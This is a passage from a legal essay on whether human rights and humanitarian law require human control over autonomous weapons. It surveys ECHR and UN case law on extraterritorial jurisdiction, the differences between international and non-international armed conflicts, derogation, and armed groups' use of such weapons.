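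This does not require an operator to approve every shot in the assault, but it rules out a gun that nobody can reach once it is on. The time available also matters. The operator had 21 minutes while the refugees covered 1,400 metres, but a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour would cover that distance in 84 seconds.

### Programming the stricter rules throughout

An army might try to avoid these changes by making the gun follow the law-enforcement rules all day. Leveringhaus and Giacca suggested this in the Oxford Martin School's *Robo-Wars* (2014) as one way to avoid reprogramming a weapon whenever a situation changes. Humanitarian law would allow this restraint because, as Shany and Shereshevsky stress, it permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them.

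The proposal would protect the refugees if it worked, but it would make the software's task harder. During the assault, the gun would have to identify an imminent threat to life and determine whether a warning or a delay might be enough. It might not fire at a rebel carrying mortar shells or directing the attack by radio, and soldiers could die as a result. An army might accept that risk on a quiet stretch of fence, but probably not at a base it expected the rebels to attack.

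Brehm doubts that anyone could adequately encode a whole body of law in a weapon, and adds that human rights law is not always stricter than humanitarian law. For example, *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* (2016) explains that police use expanding bullets and riot control agents such as tear gas, although humanitarian law explicitly prohibits both in combat. If the army had loaded a gun with expanding bullets for police work, using it against the dawn assault would therefore be unlawful.

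The proposal also assumes that a machine can apply the law-enforcement rules by itself. If those rules require a person to judge each use of force, as Brehm and others argue, a gun could not fire autonomously while following them.

Leveringhaus and Giacca also considered limiting autonomous weapons to situations where the combat rules clearly apply. The army could switch the gun on when an assault began and off when the assault ended. Brehm replies that this still depends on a person noticing that the situation has changed. At 06:15, with the rebels withdrawing and shells still landing inside the fence, the duty officer might find it hard to tell whether the assault was over.

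## Whether human rights treaties protect people attacked from a distance

The army in the earlier examples is fighting a civil war in its own country, so anyone who walks up to its fence is within the state's jurisdiction and has rights under the treaties the state has joined. Brehm notes that courts presume a state has jurisdiction even over parts of its country it no longer controls, unless the state proves otherwise.

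When an army sends an armed drone across a border, the people it attacks may fall outside the state's jurisdiction. If they do, the human rights treaty does not cover them, and no judge will consider whether a killing was a last resort, whether it respected the victim's dignity or whether an arrest was possible. The treaty also cannot require a human to make the decision to attack, however good the arguments for that requirement are.

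### From Belgrade to a checkpoint in Iraq

In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights summarized its case law on the two ways the European Convention can apply abroad. A state that has effective control of an area, usually through its army, must secure all the Convention rights there. A state whose agents have authority and control over an individual must secure the rights relevant to that individual's situation. Holding someone prisoner is clearly enough for the Convention to apply, but it is disputed whether killing someone from a distance is enough when the state has neither captured them nor taken the area.

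In 1999 NATO bombed the Serbian state television building in Belgrade, killing 16 people. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint about the bombing in *Banković and Others v. Belgium and Others* (2001), because jurisdiction under the European Convention on Human Rights is primarily territorial and no exception applied. The Court later explained that *Banković* had excluded "an instantaneous extraterritorial act" from jurisdiction, since the Convention does not recognise a "cause and effect" notion of jurisdiction. On this approach, bombing people does not in itself bring them under the Convention.

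In *Issa and Others v. Turkey* (2004), the families of Iraqi shepherds said that Turkish soldiers had killed the shepherds during an operation in northern Iraq. The Court accepted that military action could give a state temporary control over part of another country. It also said that a state must not be free to commit violations abroad that it could not commit at home. But the families lost because they could not prove that Turkey had controlled the area.

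*Pad and Others v. Turkey* (2007) concerned several Iranians killed by fire from Turkish helicopters near the Turkish-Iranian border. The Court treated the dead as within Turkey's jurisdiction, whichever side of the border they had been on. Lawyers who want the Convention to cover drone strikes cite this decision because the helicopter crews neither controlled the ground nor had the victims in custody. But the precedent is weak because Turkey admitted that its helicopters had fired and did not contest jurisdiction.

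The next two cases came from the occupation of Iraq. In *Al-Skeini and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2011), the Court found that Britain had jurisdiction over Iraqis killed during its security operations in Basra because it was an occupying power and had taken over responsibility for security in the south-east. *Jaloud v. the Netherlands* (2014) concerned a man shot in a car at a checkpoint in another area. The Court held that the Netherlands had jurisdiction over people passing through the checkpoint because it had taken on security in that area, even though it was not an occupying power.

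Brehm infers from *Jaloud* that a state's own agents need not be directly involved, because the Dutch did not man the checkpoint themselves. That may read too much into the case, since a Dutch officer had fired at the car. But the two judgments probably cover an autonomous gun that guards a road abroad, if the army using it has taken on security in the area.

Human rights treaties offer much less protection where the army has no such role. David Hart, a barrister whom Brehm cites, pointed out that if the Convention protects only people over whom a state has some control besides the power to shoot them, it would not cover a civilian whom a sniper killed from a kilometre away, but might cover civilians whom soldiers cornered in an alley and then killed.

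### The two rulings of 2021

Russia and Georgia fought a five-day war in August 2008. In January 2021, the Court's largest formation, the Grand Chamber, held in *Georgia v. Russia (II)* that the bombing and shelling during those five days fell outside Russia's jurisdiction. It reasoned that when enemy forces are fighting for control of an area "in a context of chaos", neither of them controls it. It added that the fighting also rules out authority and control over individuals. Strasbourg Observers (2025) notes the Court's further remark that humanitarian law predominantly regulates such situations.

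The Convention still applied in part during the five days of fighting. The Court found that Russia had jurisdiction over the civilians and prisoners of war it detained during that time, and a duty to investigate deaths.

Eight months later the Court decided *Carter v. Russia*, about the killing of Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer. Two men had poisoned him with radioactive polonium in London in 2006. Russia did not control the area and had not arrested him, but the Court still found that he was within Russia's jurisdiction, because the killers had exercised physical power and control over his life "in a situation of proximate targeting".

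A drone strike falls between these rulings. It may kill one carefully chosen man, as the poison did, but from several kilometres up and perhaps during a war. The Geneva Academy, a research centre that made a submission in the Ukraine case, argued that proximity should mean control over the victim's life, not physical closeness, and that the Court should treat an isolated drone strike like the helicopter fire in *Pad*. France replied that the Court had accepted this kind of link only where state agents beat people or killed them at point-blank range, outside armed conflict.

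### What the 2025 judgment changed

Ukraine complained about Russian bombing and shelling between 2014 and 16 September 2022, when Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention. In an earlier decision in the case, the Grand Chamber had said that its 2021 ruling did not place a whole phase of a war outside the Convention. It had also found jurisdiction over the downing of passenger flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine. In July 2025 it went much further and held that everyone affected by Russia's military attacks across Ukraine had been within Russia's jurisdiction.

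The European Court of Human Rights reasoned that Russia had planned these attacks strategically over years, which was "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos". In its view, by planning and carrying out attacks to take and keep Ukrainian territory, Russia had "assumed a degree of responsibility" over the people they affected. The Court took this idea from *Al-Skeini* and *Jaloud*, in which a state had taken on responsibility for an area without fully controlling it. This stretches those cases a long way, because the British and the Dutch were keeping order in places where they had soldiers, whereas a missile can hit a city that the attacker's troops never reach.

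Strasbourg Observers (2025) called the judgment a "watershed moment" for the Convention's reach over the conduct of hostilities. It was one for victims of the invasion, but its effect on other wars is much less certain, because the Court distinguished its 2021 ruling without overruling it and relied heavily on Russia's aim of annexing territory.

Several governments had asked for caution. The United Kingdom argued that killings in active combat should ordinarily stay outside the Convention even if an attack violated humanitarian law, partly because European states might have to fight legitimate wars, for instance to defend a NATO ally. The judgment comes close to a suggestion from Germany and Portugal that if the Court created a new exception, it should mainly consider whether the attacker aimed to permanently remove another member state's control over its own territory.

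Making protection depend on war aims has odd results. If an invader and the state defending itself each kill a family in the other's territory with identical missiles, the Convention may protect only the family killed by the invader. It is also unclear whether the 2025 reasoning would help the victims of an air campaign like NATO's in 1999, which was also planned but was not meant to annex territory.

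A case decided three months later confirmed that the 2021 ruling still stands. On 12 August 2008, hours before the ceasefire in Georgia, a missile hit the town of Gori and killed Stan Storimans, a Dutch journalist. A Dutch investigation concluded that it was an Iskander missile carrying cluster munitions, of a type that only Russia had. Witnesses had seen no soldiers on the square. The Dutch government argued that there had been no chaos in Gori or at the launch site, which must have been in Russia.

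In the European Court of Human Rights' *Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025), seven judges unanimously held that the killing itself was outside Russia's jurisdiction. They said that the 2021 ruling had already taken this strike into account, and that the Ukraine judgment concerned a distinct conflict with its own evidence. They found that Russia had breached only its duty to investigate. A planned long-range strike on a square without soldiers is hardly chaotic, so the decision discourages hope that the Convention now covers remote weapons in general.

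The Convention protects people better when their attackers are close. In the European Court of Human Rights case *V.T. and Others v. Azerbaijan* (2026), Azerbaijani soldiers ambushed a truck during heavy fighting in April 2016. They wounded an officer from the unrecognised "Nagorno-Karabakh Republic" so badly that he could not walk, then tortured and killed him. The Court found that Azerbaijan did not control the area but had authority and control over the wounded man. A distant drone operator who found him lying beside the truck could also have killed or spared him, but the judgment leaves open whether that would count as authority and control.

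Where there is jurisdiction, a court still has to decide what the state owed the victim. In the Ukraine case, the Court interpreted the Convention in harmony with humanitarian law as far as possible. It found violations because Russia's attacks were indiscriminate, disproportionate or directed at residential areas and civilian infrastructure. It did not consider whether a person must decide on each strike.

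### The Human Rights Committee, the United States and customary law

The UN Human Rights Committee applies a much wider test to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under paragraph 63 of General Comment 36, a state owes duties to people outside any territory it controls if its military or other activities affect their right to life "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". This test does not depend on what the state is fighting for or how close its soldiers are. Poland urged the European Court of Human Rights to take the test into account in the Ukraine case, but the Court continued to use its own categories.

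The test is about whether an effect on people's right to life was foreseeable, so it can apply even if an army says it could not foresee whom an autonomous weapon would kill. An officer who releases such a weapon over an inhabited valley can foresee that somebody there may die. The test would be harder to apply if a fault sent the weapon into a different valley, because the officer might have had no reason to expect danger there.

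The United States does not accept that the Covenant applies outside a state's territory. The treaty covers individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the United States reads these words as two conditions that must both be met. On that reading, the Covenant would not protect even a prisoner whom American soldiers were holding abroad. The Committee's comment does not oblige the United States to change its position.

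Poland also cited a 2005 judgment in which the International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible for violations of the Covenant in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The judgment is good authority against the American view, but weaker authority for applying the Covenant to a strike by a state with no troops on the ground, because Uganda was occupying part of the Congo.

Customary human rights law also binds states that deny a treaty applies beyond their borders. Brehm quotes Nils Melzer's view that the conditions for lethal force under customary law "virtually coincide" with the right to life in the treaties. A government that denies the Covenant applies abroad may therefore still be acting unlawfully if it kills someone arbitrarily there. But states agree far more widely on the ban on arbitrary killing than on any duty to have a person decide on each strike. Victims who rely on customary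 law also have no treaty body to complain to, and Brehm expects people harmed abroad by autonomous weapons to face formidable difficulties in the courts of the state that used the weapons.

### When nobody selected the victim

Suppose two neighbouring states are at war. In one operation, a drone operator watches a man in a valley across the border for two days and fires a missile when he leaves his house. In another, an officer releases an autonomous weapon to search the valley for six hours and attack anyone its software classifies as an armed soldier. The weapon kills a hunter whom no human had looked at.

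| Test | The operator chose the man | The weapon selected the hunter |
|---|---|---|
| *Georgia v. Russia (II)*, if the strike is part of chaotic fighting for control of an area | Not covered | Not covered |
| The 2025 Ukraine judgment, if the strike is part of a planned campaign to seize territory | Covered | Probably covered |
| *Carter*, if the state had physical power over the victim's life through proximate targeting | Arguable | Harder to argue |
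| Human Rights Committee, if the effect on the right to life was direct and reasonably foreseeable | Covered | Covered if the officer could foresee deaths in the valley |
| The United States' reading of the Covenant | Not covered | Not covered |

Under most of these tests, it makes little difference who selected the victim. The 2025 judgment covers all "individuals affected" by Russia's attacks, including people in their homes and in shelters whom no gunner had singled out. Selection matters mainly if a test requires the state to have power over a particular person.

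Melzer argues that a state with enough factual control to carry out a targeted killing also has enough to be responsible for failing to respect the victim's right to life. Brehm points out that Melzer is writing only about the deliberate killing of individually selected people. A weapon that matches patterns selects a type of person, so its use may not always create the link between the state and the victim. This is a fair reading of Melzer's definition, but his reasoning does not seem to depend on anyone knowing who the victim is, since the army has as much power to end the hunter's life as that of the man it watched.

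Melzer also distinguishes the duty to respect life from the duty to protect it, with the duty to protect depending on how much control the state actually has over the place or the person. This distinction could greatly affect where human control is required. If a human decision is part of what makes a killing non-arbitrary, the army would have to ensure one wherever it kills. If it is an additional safeguard that states must organise, the army might have to ensure one only where it has more control, such as at a checkpoint.

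Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, reads *Al-Skeini* as excluding drone strikes where the state has neither control of the area nor physical control of the person. On that reading, removing the operator would make no difference, since the man in the first operation was not protected either. But Milanovic was describing the Court's approach, and he would like the Court to change it. In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia, Merits Amicus Curiae Brief*, Milanovic and Shah (2023) asked the Court, on behalf of the University of Nottingham's Human Rights Law Centre, to find jurisdiction whenever a state kills someone through one of its agents, from near or far. The officer who released the weapon would presumably count as an agent, so the hunter would be covered too.

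Rosén, another scholar whom Brehm discusses, argues that drones can create the link because long surveillance, combined with the ability to strike at once, gives a state some control over the people below, even if its soldiers are on another continent. Brehm doubts that this applies to autonomous weapons, because the people using them may neither see nor know the targets. But Brehm also notes that Rosén's argument depends on the capability to watch and strike, not on a person's direct part in selecting the target.

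If protection depends on capability, how long a weapon stays matters more than whether it is autonomous. A gun that covers a mountain pass for three months determines where people dare to walk, much as a checkpoint does. A munition that crosses the valley in ten minutes can kill the people who live there just as easily, but it doesn't give the attacker that control over where they go.

Brehm favours finding jurisdiction. Some lawyers argue that mass surveillance gives a state "virtual control" over people abroad. If so, Brehm reasons, a state must also have jurisdiction over people whom its machine watches and may attack, under rules they do not know and cannot influence. There is now some support for the idea that a state can have control without being physically present. The European Court of Human Rights lists among its jurisdiction cases a 2024 decision on French jurisdiction over data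 that France retrieved remotely from users of EncroChat, an encrypted phone service, some of them in the United Kingdom. But that case concerned data, and the Court has been much more reluctant to find jurisdiction over killing in war.

Brehm also argues, more convincingly, that states should not be able to escape their human rights duties by adopting a technology that reduces human control. If jurisdiction depended on a soldier choosing the victim, an army could avoid any duty to keep a human in charge by using a weapon that selects its own targets.

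The Geneva Academy suggested a more modest solution, in which the Court would treat the duties to plan and control an operation beforehand as separate from responsibility for the killing, as it already does with the duty to investigate a death. This would suit autonomous weapons, because officers and engineers may set the target profile and limits at home, where the state plainly has jurisdiction. But the Court has not adopted the idea, and a duty to plan carefully would not necessarily require anyone to watch the strike.

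### Rulings and state practice that could settle the question

More judgments about the invasion of Ukraine would probably not settle how far the Convention reaches in other wars. The most useful case would concern a planned long-range strike by a state that is still bound by the Convention and does not seek territory. If the Grand Chamber found jurisdiction there, little of *Banković* or the 2021 ruling would still stand. If the weapon was autonomous, the judges might also have to decide whether control means choosing a person or having the power to kill whoever comes within range.

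A ruling by the International Court of Justice on a strike by a state with no troops on the ground would do the most to clarify the Covenant, although the United States might still reject the ruling. Governments could also settle much of this through their own conduct. The United Kingdom argued before the European Court of Human Rights that states do not think the Convention applies when they fight other states abroad, because they do not derogate from it (formally suspend some of its obligations) for those wars. That argument would be much weaker if governments began to derogate for such wars, or if their military manuals applied the right to life to strikes abroad.

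Humanitarian law has no comparable threshold, because it binds the parties to a conflict wherever they attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise require human control whenever such a weapon is used, regardless of the victim's link with the state.

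## How the requirement differs between international and non-international conflicts

A government that fights rebels at home cannot claim that the people it shoots are outside its jurisdiction. According to *The relationship between international humanitarian and human rights law where it matters* (Sassòli and Olson, 2008), some states deny that human rights law applies in armed conflict, but none has ever specifically denied that it applies to a civil war on its own territory.

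That is one reason why human rights law usually matters more in non-international conflicts. The other reasons are that humanitarian law's treaty rules for civil wars are short and do not say clearly when the army may kill a rebel. The argument that human rights law requires a person to decide is therefore strongest in a civil war and weakest in a battle between two regular armies.

### Who counts as a fighter

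In a war between states, members of the armed forces are combatants. The enemy may attack them because they are part of their own side's military strength. In return, they may lawfully fight, and a state that captures them may not punish them merely for doing so.

Governments did not want to give rebels the right to fight that combatants have in international conflicts, so the treaties for non-international conflicts never use the word "combatant". Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions protects people "taking no active part in hostilities". Additional Protocol II, a 1977 treaty on civil wars, protects civilians unless and for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Read literally, these rules could mean that everyone in a civil war is a civilian, and that the army may shoot a rebel only while he is fighting.

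Sassòli and Olson give several reasons against this reading. If everyone were a civilian, the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians would make no sense. Article 3 also mentions members of armed forces "who have laid down their arms", which suggests that a fighter has to do something to leave the fight. And an army that could fire only at rebels who were already attacking would always be reacting, while the rebels could hit and run.

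Customary law does not settle the matter either. A 2005 ICRC study found that at least 136 of its 161 customary rules apply in both kinds of conflict, but that state practice was ambiguous on whether members of armed opposition groups are civilians.

Even if fighters are lawful targets at any time, the army still has to know who they are. States formally enrol and discharge their soldiers and put them in uniform, whereas rebels join and leave informally and hide their membership. The rebel movement may also have a political or charitable wing whose members never fight. Sassòli and Olson favour a test under which the army may attack people who are taking a direct part in hostilities or whose function in the group is to do so, but that function is not visible on camera.

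Suppose a weapon searches for people carrying rifles. On a front line between two armies, nearly everyone it finds will be a soldier. In a rebel district, there might be 100 fighters with rifles and 900 farmers who carry them to guard their animals. If the weapon is equally likely to find each of them, nine out of ten people it finds will be farmers, even if its software never mistakes a stick for a rifle.

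The missing information is each man's role, which a better camera would not supply. Armies learn this from informers, intercepted calls and long observation. They could load the faces of known fighters into the weapon, but such lists go out of date when people leave the group.

Marco Sassòli is nevertheless hopeful about autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014), he argues that targeting decisions do not involve subjective value judgements that a machine could not make. Like Schmitt and Thurnher, he adds that a robot can hold its fire until somebody has established that the target is legitimate.

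That patience would help when a rebel eventually raises his rifle, but less when the army wants to attack a rebel for his role while he is doing nothing. Sassòli also requires that the machine be able to perceive the information that humanitarian law makes relevant, and that people constantly update it on the military advantage of possible targets. Those conditions seem harder to meet in a civil war, where the relevant information is often about a person's place in a hidden organisation.

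Sassòli and Olson would choose between the combat rules and the law-enforcement rules case by case. They describe a sliding scale from a soldier in Franco's army at the Battle of the Ebro, in the Spanish Civil War, to a lone member of the Colombian rebel group FARC in a Bogotá supermarket. They consider both how much control the government has over the place and how sure the army is that the target is a fighter. Where neither side clearly controls an area, greater certainty makes the combat rules more likely to apply.

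This point also matters for autonomous weapons, although it was not made about them. If nobody has established who a man is, the combat rules may not apply to shooting him, in which case the army could not rely on the greater freedom those rules give it.

The label "non-international" is only a rough guide to what the requirement demands. Sassòli and Olson see no real difference between the Sri Lankan army's fight against the Tamil Tigers in northern Sri Lanka in 2008 and the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. They also acknowledge that soldiers need clear instructions and the same reflexes in both kinds of war, so they propose writing precise rules of engagement for each operation and sortie. An officer could enter such rules as settings in an autonomous weapon, but would have to know that the facts behind the rules still held when the weapon fired.

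### Wars between armies, occupation and prison camps

Human rights law has a smaller role in combat between regular armies, partly because the law of international conflicts is detailed and soldiers can rarely make arrests on a battlefield. The European Convention also fits such combat badly. It allows lethal force to defend someone from "unlawful violence", but as Kretzmer (2009) notes in *Rethinking the Application of IHL in Non-International Armed Conflicts*, an enemy soldier who attacks only military targets and obeys the laws of war is not acting unlawfully. This exception to the right to life fits a civil war much better, because a rebel who shoots at government troops is committing a crime under the country's own law.

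Occupation is different, although the law classes it as international armed conflict. The occupying army has to keep public order, has troops present who can make arrests, and usually has jurisdiction over the residents. If it used an autonomous weapon to enforce a curfew, the law-enforcement rules would govern any killing. The combat rules can still apply when armed groups fight the occupier, and then it may be unclear whether the conflict is international or non-international. Kretzmer notes that Israel's Supreme Court treated the fighting in the Occupied Territories as international, while a UN inquiry in 2001 thought that any armed conflict there should count as non-international because only one state was involved.

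Soldiers can lawfully be bombed in their barracks, but once they are prisoners of war, humanitarian law itself protects them with limits close to the rules for police use of force. The Third Geneva Convention restricts the use of weapons against escaping prisoners and requires an official inquiry whenever a sentry may have killed or seriously injured a prisoner.

### Turkey and Chechnya compared with Iraq

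The European Court of Human Rights has judged operations in several internal conflicts much as it would judge a police operation. In *Ergi v. Turkey* (1998), security forces had set an ambush for PKK fighters near a village in south-east Turkey, and a bullet killed a villager, Havva Ergi. The Court could not establish who fired it, but still found a violation of the right to life because the forces had not planned the ambush carefully enough to protect the villagers, including from PKK fire.

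In *Güleç v. Turkey* (1998), gendarmes fired a machine gun from an armoured vehicle during a violent demonstration, and a bullet fragment killed 15-year-old Ahmet Güleç. The gendarmes apparently had no truncheons, shields, water cannon, rubber bullets or tear gas. The Court accepted that force might have been justified but found this lack of equipment unacceptable in a region under a state of emergency, where the authorities could have expected disorder.

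*Isayeva v. Russia* (2005) concerned much heavier violence. In February 2000, Chechen fighters entered the village of Katyr-Yurt, and Russian aircraft dropped large unguided bombs on it. Zara Isayeva's son and three nieces died as the family tried to leave. The Court accepted that Russia might need its army and combat weapons in Chechnya. But Russia had not declared a state of emergency or derogated from the Convention, so the Court judged the bombing against a "normal legal background". It held that using such bombs in a populated area without first evacuating the civilians was impossible to reconcile with the caution expected of a law-enforcement body.

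However, the Court applied police rules only partly. Kretzmer quotes Nils Melzer's observation that it decided *Isayeva* by the standards of combat, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks. In *Ergi*, it also asked whether the forces had taken "all feasible precautions", a phrase from humanitarian law. In *Özkan v. Turkey* (2004), it did not regard massive return fire at a village as disproportionate, although the fire seriously injured a young girl. It took into account that no other civilians were injured.

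The victims in *Ergi*, *Güleç* and *Isayeva* were not fighters. Sassòli and Olson read *Isayeva* as suggesting that a state must minimise lethal force even in a lawful operation against fighters. However, they knew of no complaint to an international human rights body about the bombing of fighters who were still in the fight. They report that some observers infer from the lack of complaints that such killings do not violate the right to life, because it would be "unthinkable" for a FARC member's family to bring a case.

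Other human rights bodies have ruled both ways. In the UN Human Rights Committee's *Guerrero* case (1982), Colombian police went to a house to free a kidnapped man and found it empty. They waited there and shot the suspected kidnappers without warning as they arrived, much as a gun set to fire at anyone who came through the door would have done. The Committee found that Colombia had arbitrarily deprived the suspects of their lives.

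The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights took the opposite approach in the *Tablada* case (1997), about an armed group that had attacked an army base in Argentina. It held that soldiers could attack the civilians who took part in the assault "to the same extent as combatants", and protected only bystanders and attackers who had surrendered. The Commission did not consider whether the army could have arrested the remaining attackers instead. This is the best precedent for an army that wants to use an autonomous gun to defend its fence against a night assault, but it does not support using the gun once the assault is over.

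None of these rulings required a person to decide on each shot. The European cases mostly criticised commanders' advance decisions about where to fight and what equipment to bring. An army that launched an autonomous weapon near a village would have to plan for the rebels' response, and would need less forceful means for dealing with a crowd. Careful advance planning might meet this demanding standard.

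*Hassan v. the United Kingdom* (2014) shows that the Court can treat a war between states very differently. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, British troops looking for a senior member of the ruling party took his brother, Tarek Hassan, to a detention camp. They released him after deciding that he was a civilian and no threat. The Convention's list of permitted reasons for detention does not include holding prisoners of war or dangerous civilians without charge, and Britain had not derogated from the Convention.

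The Court found no violation by 13 votes to 4. It read the Geneva Conventions' powers of detention into the European Convention, as Britain had asked it to, but said it could do this only in an international armed conflict. The dissenting judges thought that a state wanting such powers had to derogate from the Convention.

*Hassan* concerned detention, which raises a different question from killing, but the European Court has since interpreted the right to life in harmony with humanitarian law in its 2025 judgment on Ukraine. In a war between states, the Court is therefore likely to ask first what humanitarian law allows. The Turkish and Chechen cases make that much less certain in a civil war, where the state may have to justify its use of force as law enforcement.

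### Suspending rights in an emergency

Under Article 15 of the European Convention, a state may derogate from its obligations in a war or other public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Its measures must go no further than the situation strictly requires and must be consistent with its other international duties. It may derogate from the right to life only for deaths resulting from lawful acts of war.

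The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has a similar test but makes no such exception for acts of war. It also requires the state to proclaim the emergency officially and then notify the other parties. According to Kretzmer, a derogation is unlawful without the proclamation, but failure to notify the other states does not in itself make a derogation unlawful.

States at war have less need to derogate from the Covenant than from the European Convention, even though the Covenant looks stricter. The Covenant forbids only "arbitrary" killing, and humanitarian law helps define that word. The European Convention instead lists the purposes for which a state may use lethal force, and bombing enemy soldiers asleep in their barracks does not clearly serve any of them. A state bound by the Convention must therefore derogate or persuade the Court to read humanitarian law's combat rules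 into the text, as the Court did with the detention rules in *Hassan*.

It is unclear whether the exception for acts of war covers civil wars. Sassòli and Olson cite the international lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck, who argues that the exception refers only to international conflicts. If so, a government at war with rebels could suspend other rights but would still have to justify every killing under the ordinary test, even if the Court applied that test flexibly.

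A derogation would also have a limited effect on the requirement for human control. It could free an army from showing that each death in combat was absolutely necessary, the test on which much of the argument for individual judgement relies. But the exception covers only lawful acts of war, so if humanitarian law requires a person to supervise the weapon, the army still has to provide one. If a human decision is part of the right to life itself, as Shany and Shereshevsky argue, the Covenant does not allow a state to suspend it.

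### Permission to kill or only a limit

Lawyers who say that an army may kill rebels under humanitarian law often assume that this law grants permission, while others think it only restricts violence that the government must justify in some other way. The difference seldom matters between armies, because Additional Protocol I expressly gives combatants the right to take part in hostilities, whereas the treaties on civil wars give no one that right.

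Kretzmer supports the second view with a historical argument. When states adopted Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions in 1949, they had not yet written the main human rights treaties, and they assumed that international law would otherwise leave governments unrestrained in civil wars. They meant the article to protect people, but now that human rights law restrains governments more tightly, applying the law of war can reduce that protection.

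Kretzmer therefore proposes that human rights law should apply outside international conflicts unless the violence is so widespread and organised that nobody could reasonably expect the state to use police methods. As a rule of thumb, he suggests the test in Additional Protocol II, which requires rebels to control enough territory to carry out sustained military operations. A government that chose to apply the rules of combat once that threshold was met should also accept some of their burdens, ideally by recognising rebels who meet the usual conditions as combatants. It could then no longer both kill them as soldiers and prosecute the survivors merely for fighting.

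In *Thou Shall Not Kill* (2014), Kretzmer and two co-authors reach the related conclusion that in an internal conflict the state may depart from law-enforcement rules only in actual hostilities, where following those rules is not feasible.

The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol II supports the opposing view, stating that members of armed forces or armed groups "may be attacked at any time". The *Tablada* decision also supports it. State practice is less helpful, since Sassòli and Olson found that some governments let human rights law prevail when fighting rebels, some apply the rules for wars between states, and some combine the two.

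British courts have considered the same question about detention. Serdar Mohammed brought a case after British troops held him in Afghanistan, and in 2015 the Court of Appeal ruled that humanitarian law gives no authority to detain people in a non-international conflict. In 2017 the Supreme Court found that authority in UN Security Council resolutions. By analogy, a government might need authority to kill from outside humanitarian law. It would usually find that authority in its own constitution and statutes, which human rights law limits.

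If humanitarian law itself permits attacks on rebels, an officer who launches an autonomous weapon at them needs to show that they are fighters and that the attack obeys the combat rules. If it only limits such attacks, the officer must first show why police methods would not work there. Until then the law-enforcement rules apply, and Brehm reads them as requiring a person to take part in every use of force.

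Kretzmer's history convincingly explains why states adopted Article 3, but his proposals describe what the law should be. Since 1949 states have accepted many more combat rules for civil wars. It would be odd to regulate attacks on fighters in such detail if those attacks were lawful only when arrest was impossible. The Human Rights Committee holds that killings consistent with humanitarian law are in general not arbitrary, which avoids a choice between the combat rules and a duty to arrest where possible. On its view, the combat rules decide most cases in real fighting, but complying with them does not always make a killing lawful.

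### When violence becomes an armed conflict

Below a certain level of violence, there is no non-international armed conflict and the combat rules do not apply. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set the leading test in its 1995 *Tadić* decision, which required "protracted armed violence" involving at least one organised armed group. Lawyers divide this test into two thresholds, the intensity of the violence and the organisation of the group.

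In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Threshold of Non-International Armed Conflict* (2016), Radin and Coats list the signs judges look for. Signs of intensity include the number of casualties, the destruction, the kinds of weapons used, the spread of the clashes and the flight of civilians. Signs of organisation include a command structure, supplies, discipline and the ability to state a common position. No single sign is essential, but Radin and Coats argue that a group must at least have enough control over its members to be able to obey humanitarian law, whether or not it does.

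Governments used to resist acknowledging civil wars because they feared legitimizing rebels. Radin and Coats note that some now welcome the classification, since the combat rules give them more freedom than human rights law does. Anything that helps a group cross the thresholds for armed conflict may therefore expose its members to attack.

Autonomous weapons could make intense violence easier. With a swarm of cheap armed drones, five people might cause destruction that once took hundreds. It is less clear whether five people can be an organised armed group. They might be able to obey the law, and the police might be unable to cope with them. But the treaties refer to "parties" to a conflict, and the drafters probably did not imagine one so small. Radin and Coats warn that accepting such a group would leave almost nothing of the organisation test.

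The same weapons could also keep a group below the threshold. If its commanders released most of their weapons without being able to adjust them when circumstances changed, the group might lose the ability to obey humanitarian law. Radin and Coats stress that this loss of control would have to be widespread, because a few reckless launches would still be violations by an organised group. Strangely, by giving up control, the rebels would make it harder for the government to treat them as fighters and would gain more protection from human rights law.

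Machines may also change how judges measure the intensity of fighting. Radin and Coats ask whether, if drones mostly destroy other drones, that destruction should count as much as deaths. If it did, a battle in which nobody died could begin an armed conflict, and the government could then legally kill people for belonging to the armed group. That is a good reason to give deaths more weight than destroyed equipment.

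An international armed conflict can start with far less violence than a non-international one. Brehm considers an autonomous border gun that malfunctions in peacetime and fires at a neighbouring state's guards. Drawing on a doctoral thesis by Djemila Carron, Brehm concludes that the shots alone would not start an international armed conflict, because the state that installed the gun did not intend to fight its neighbour. Human rights law would still govern the shots. However, the neighbour could reasonably assume that the attack was deliberate and respond with force, which might well start a war.

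### Armed groups that use autonomous weapons

Most wars involve non-state armed groups. *Mitigating the Risk of Autonomous Weapon Misuse by Insurgent Groups* (2022) cites a count in which only 6 of the 103 armed conflicts between 1989 and 1997 were between states. It predicts that these groups will get sophisticated autonomous weapons mainly from friendly governments, as Hezbollah got missiles and training. Radin and Coats think groups could also build simpler weapons from commercial parts and 3D-printed drones.

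A group might use such weapons to break the law deliberately, or might break it because it does not understand them. Humanitarian law does not explicitly require a state to review the legality of a weapon it intends only to transfer, or to train its recipients. *Mitigating the Risk of Autonomous Weapon Misuse by Insurgent Groups* argues that both gaps are serious reasons to expect more violations. A rebel commander may therefore have a legal duty to foresee what a weapon will do but lack the knowledge to do so.

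Humanitarian law binds rebels and governments equally. Whether human rights law binds rebels at all is controversial, and Sassòli and Olson think it could at most govern how rebels treat people in areas they control. Sassòli and Olson find it reasonable to hold armed groups only to humanitarian law and the country's own law, under which every killing by a rebel is a crime anyway. Governments can send police and hold trials, but rebels who capture soldiers instead of killing them often face accusations of hostage-taking.

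The source of any duty to keep a person in charge therefore affects who has to obey it. If humanitarian law requires human judgement, as the ICRC believes, the requirement applies to rebel drones as well as army drones. If the duty comes only from human rights law, the army must keep an operator while the rebels may not have to. This difference would not be unusual, since human rights law often imposes more duties on governments than on their opponents, but armies would surely object. Kretzmer's proposal for minimum humanitarian standards that bind every party, in war and in lesser violence, could provide a common rule.

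### One loitering weapon in four settings

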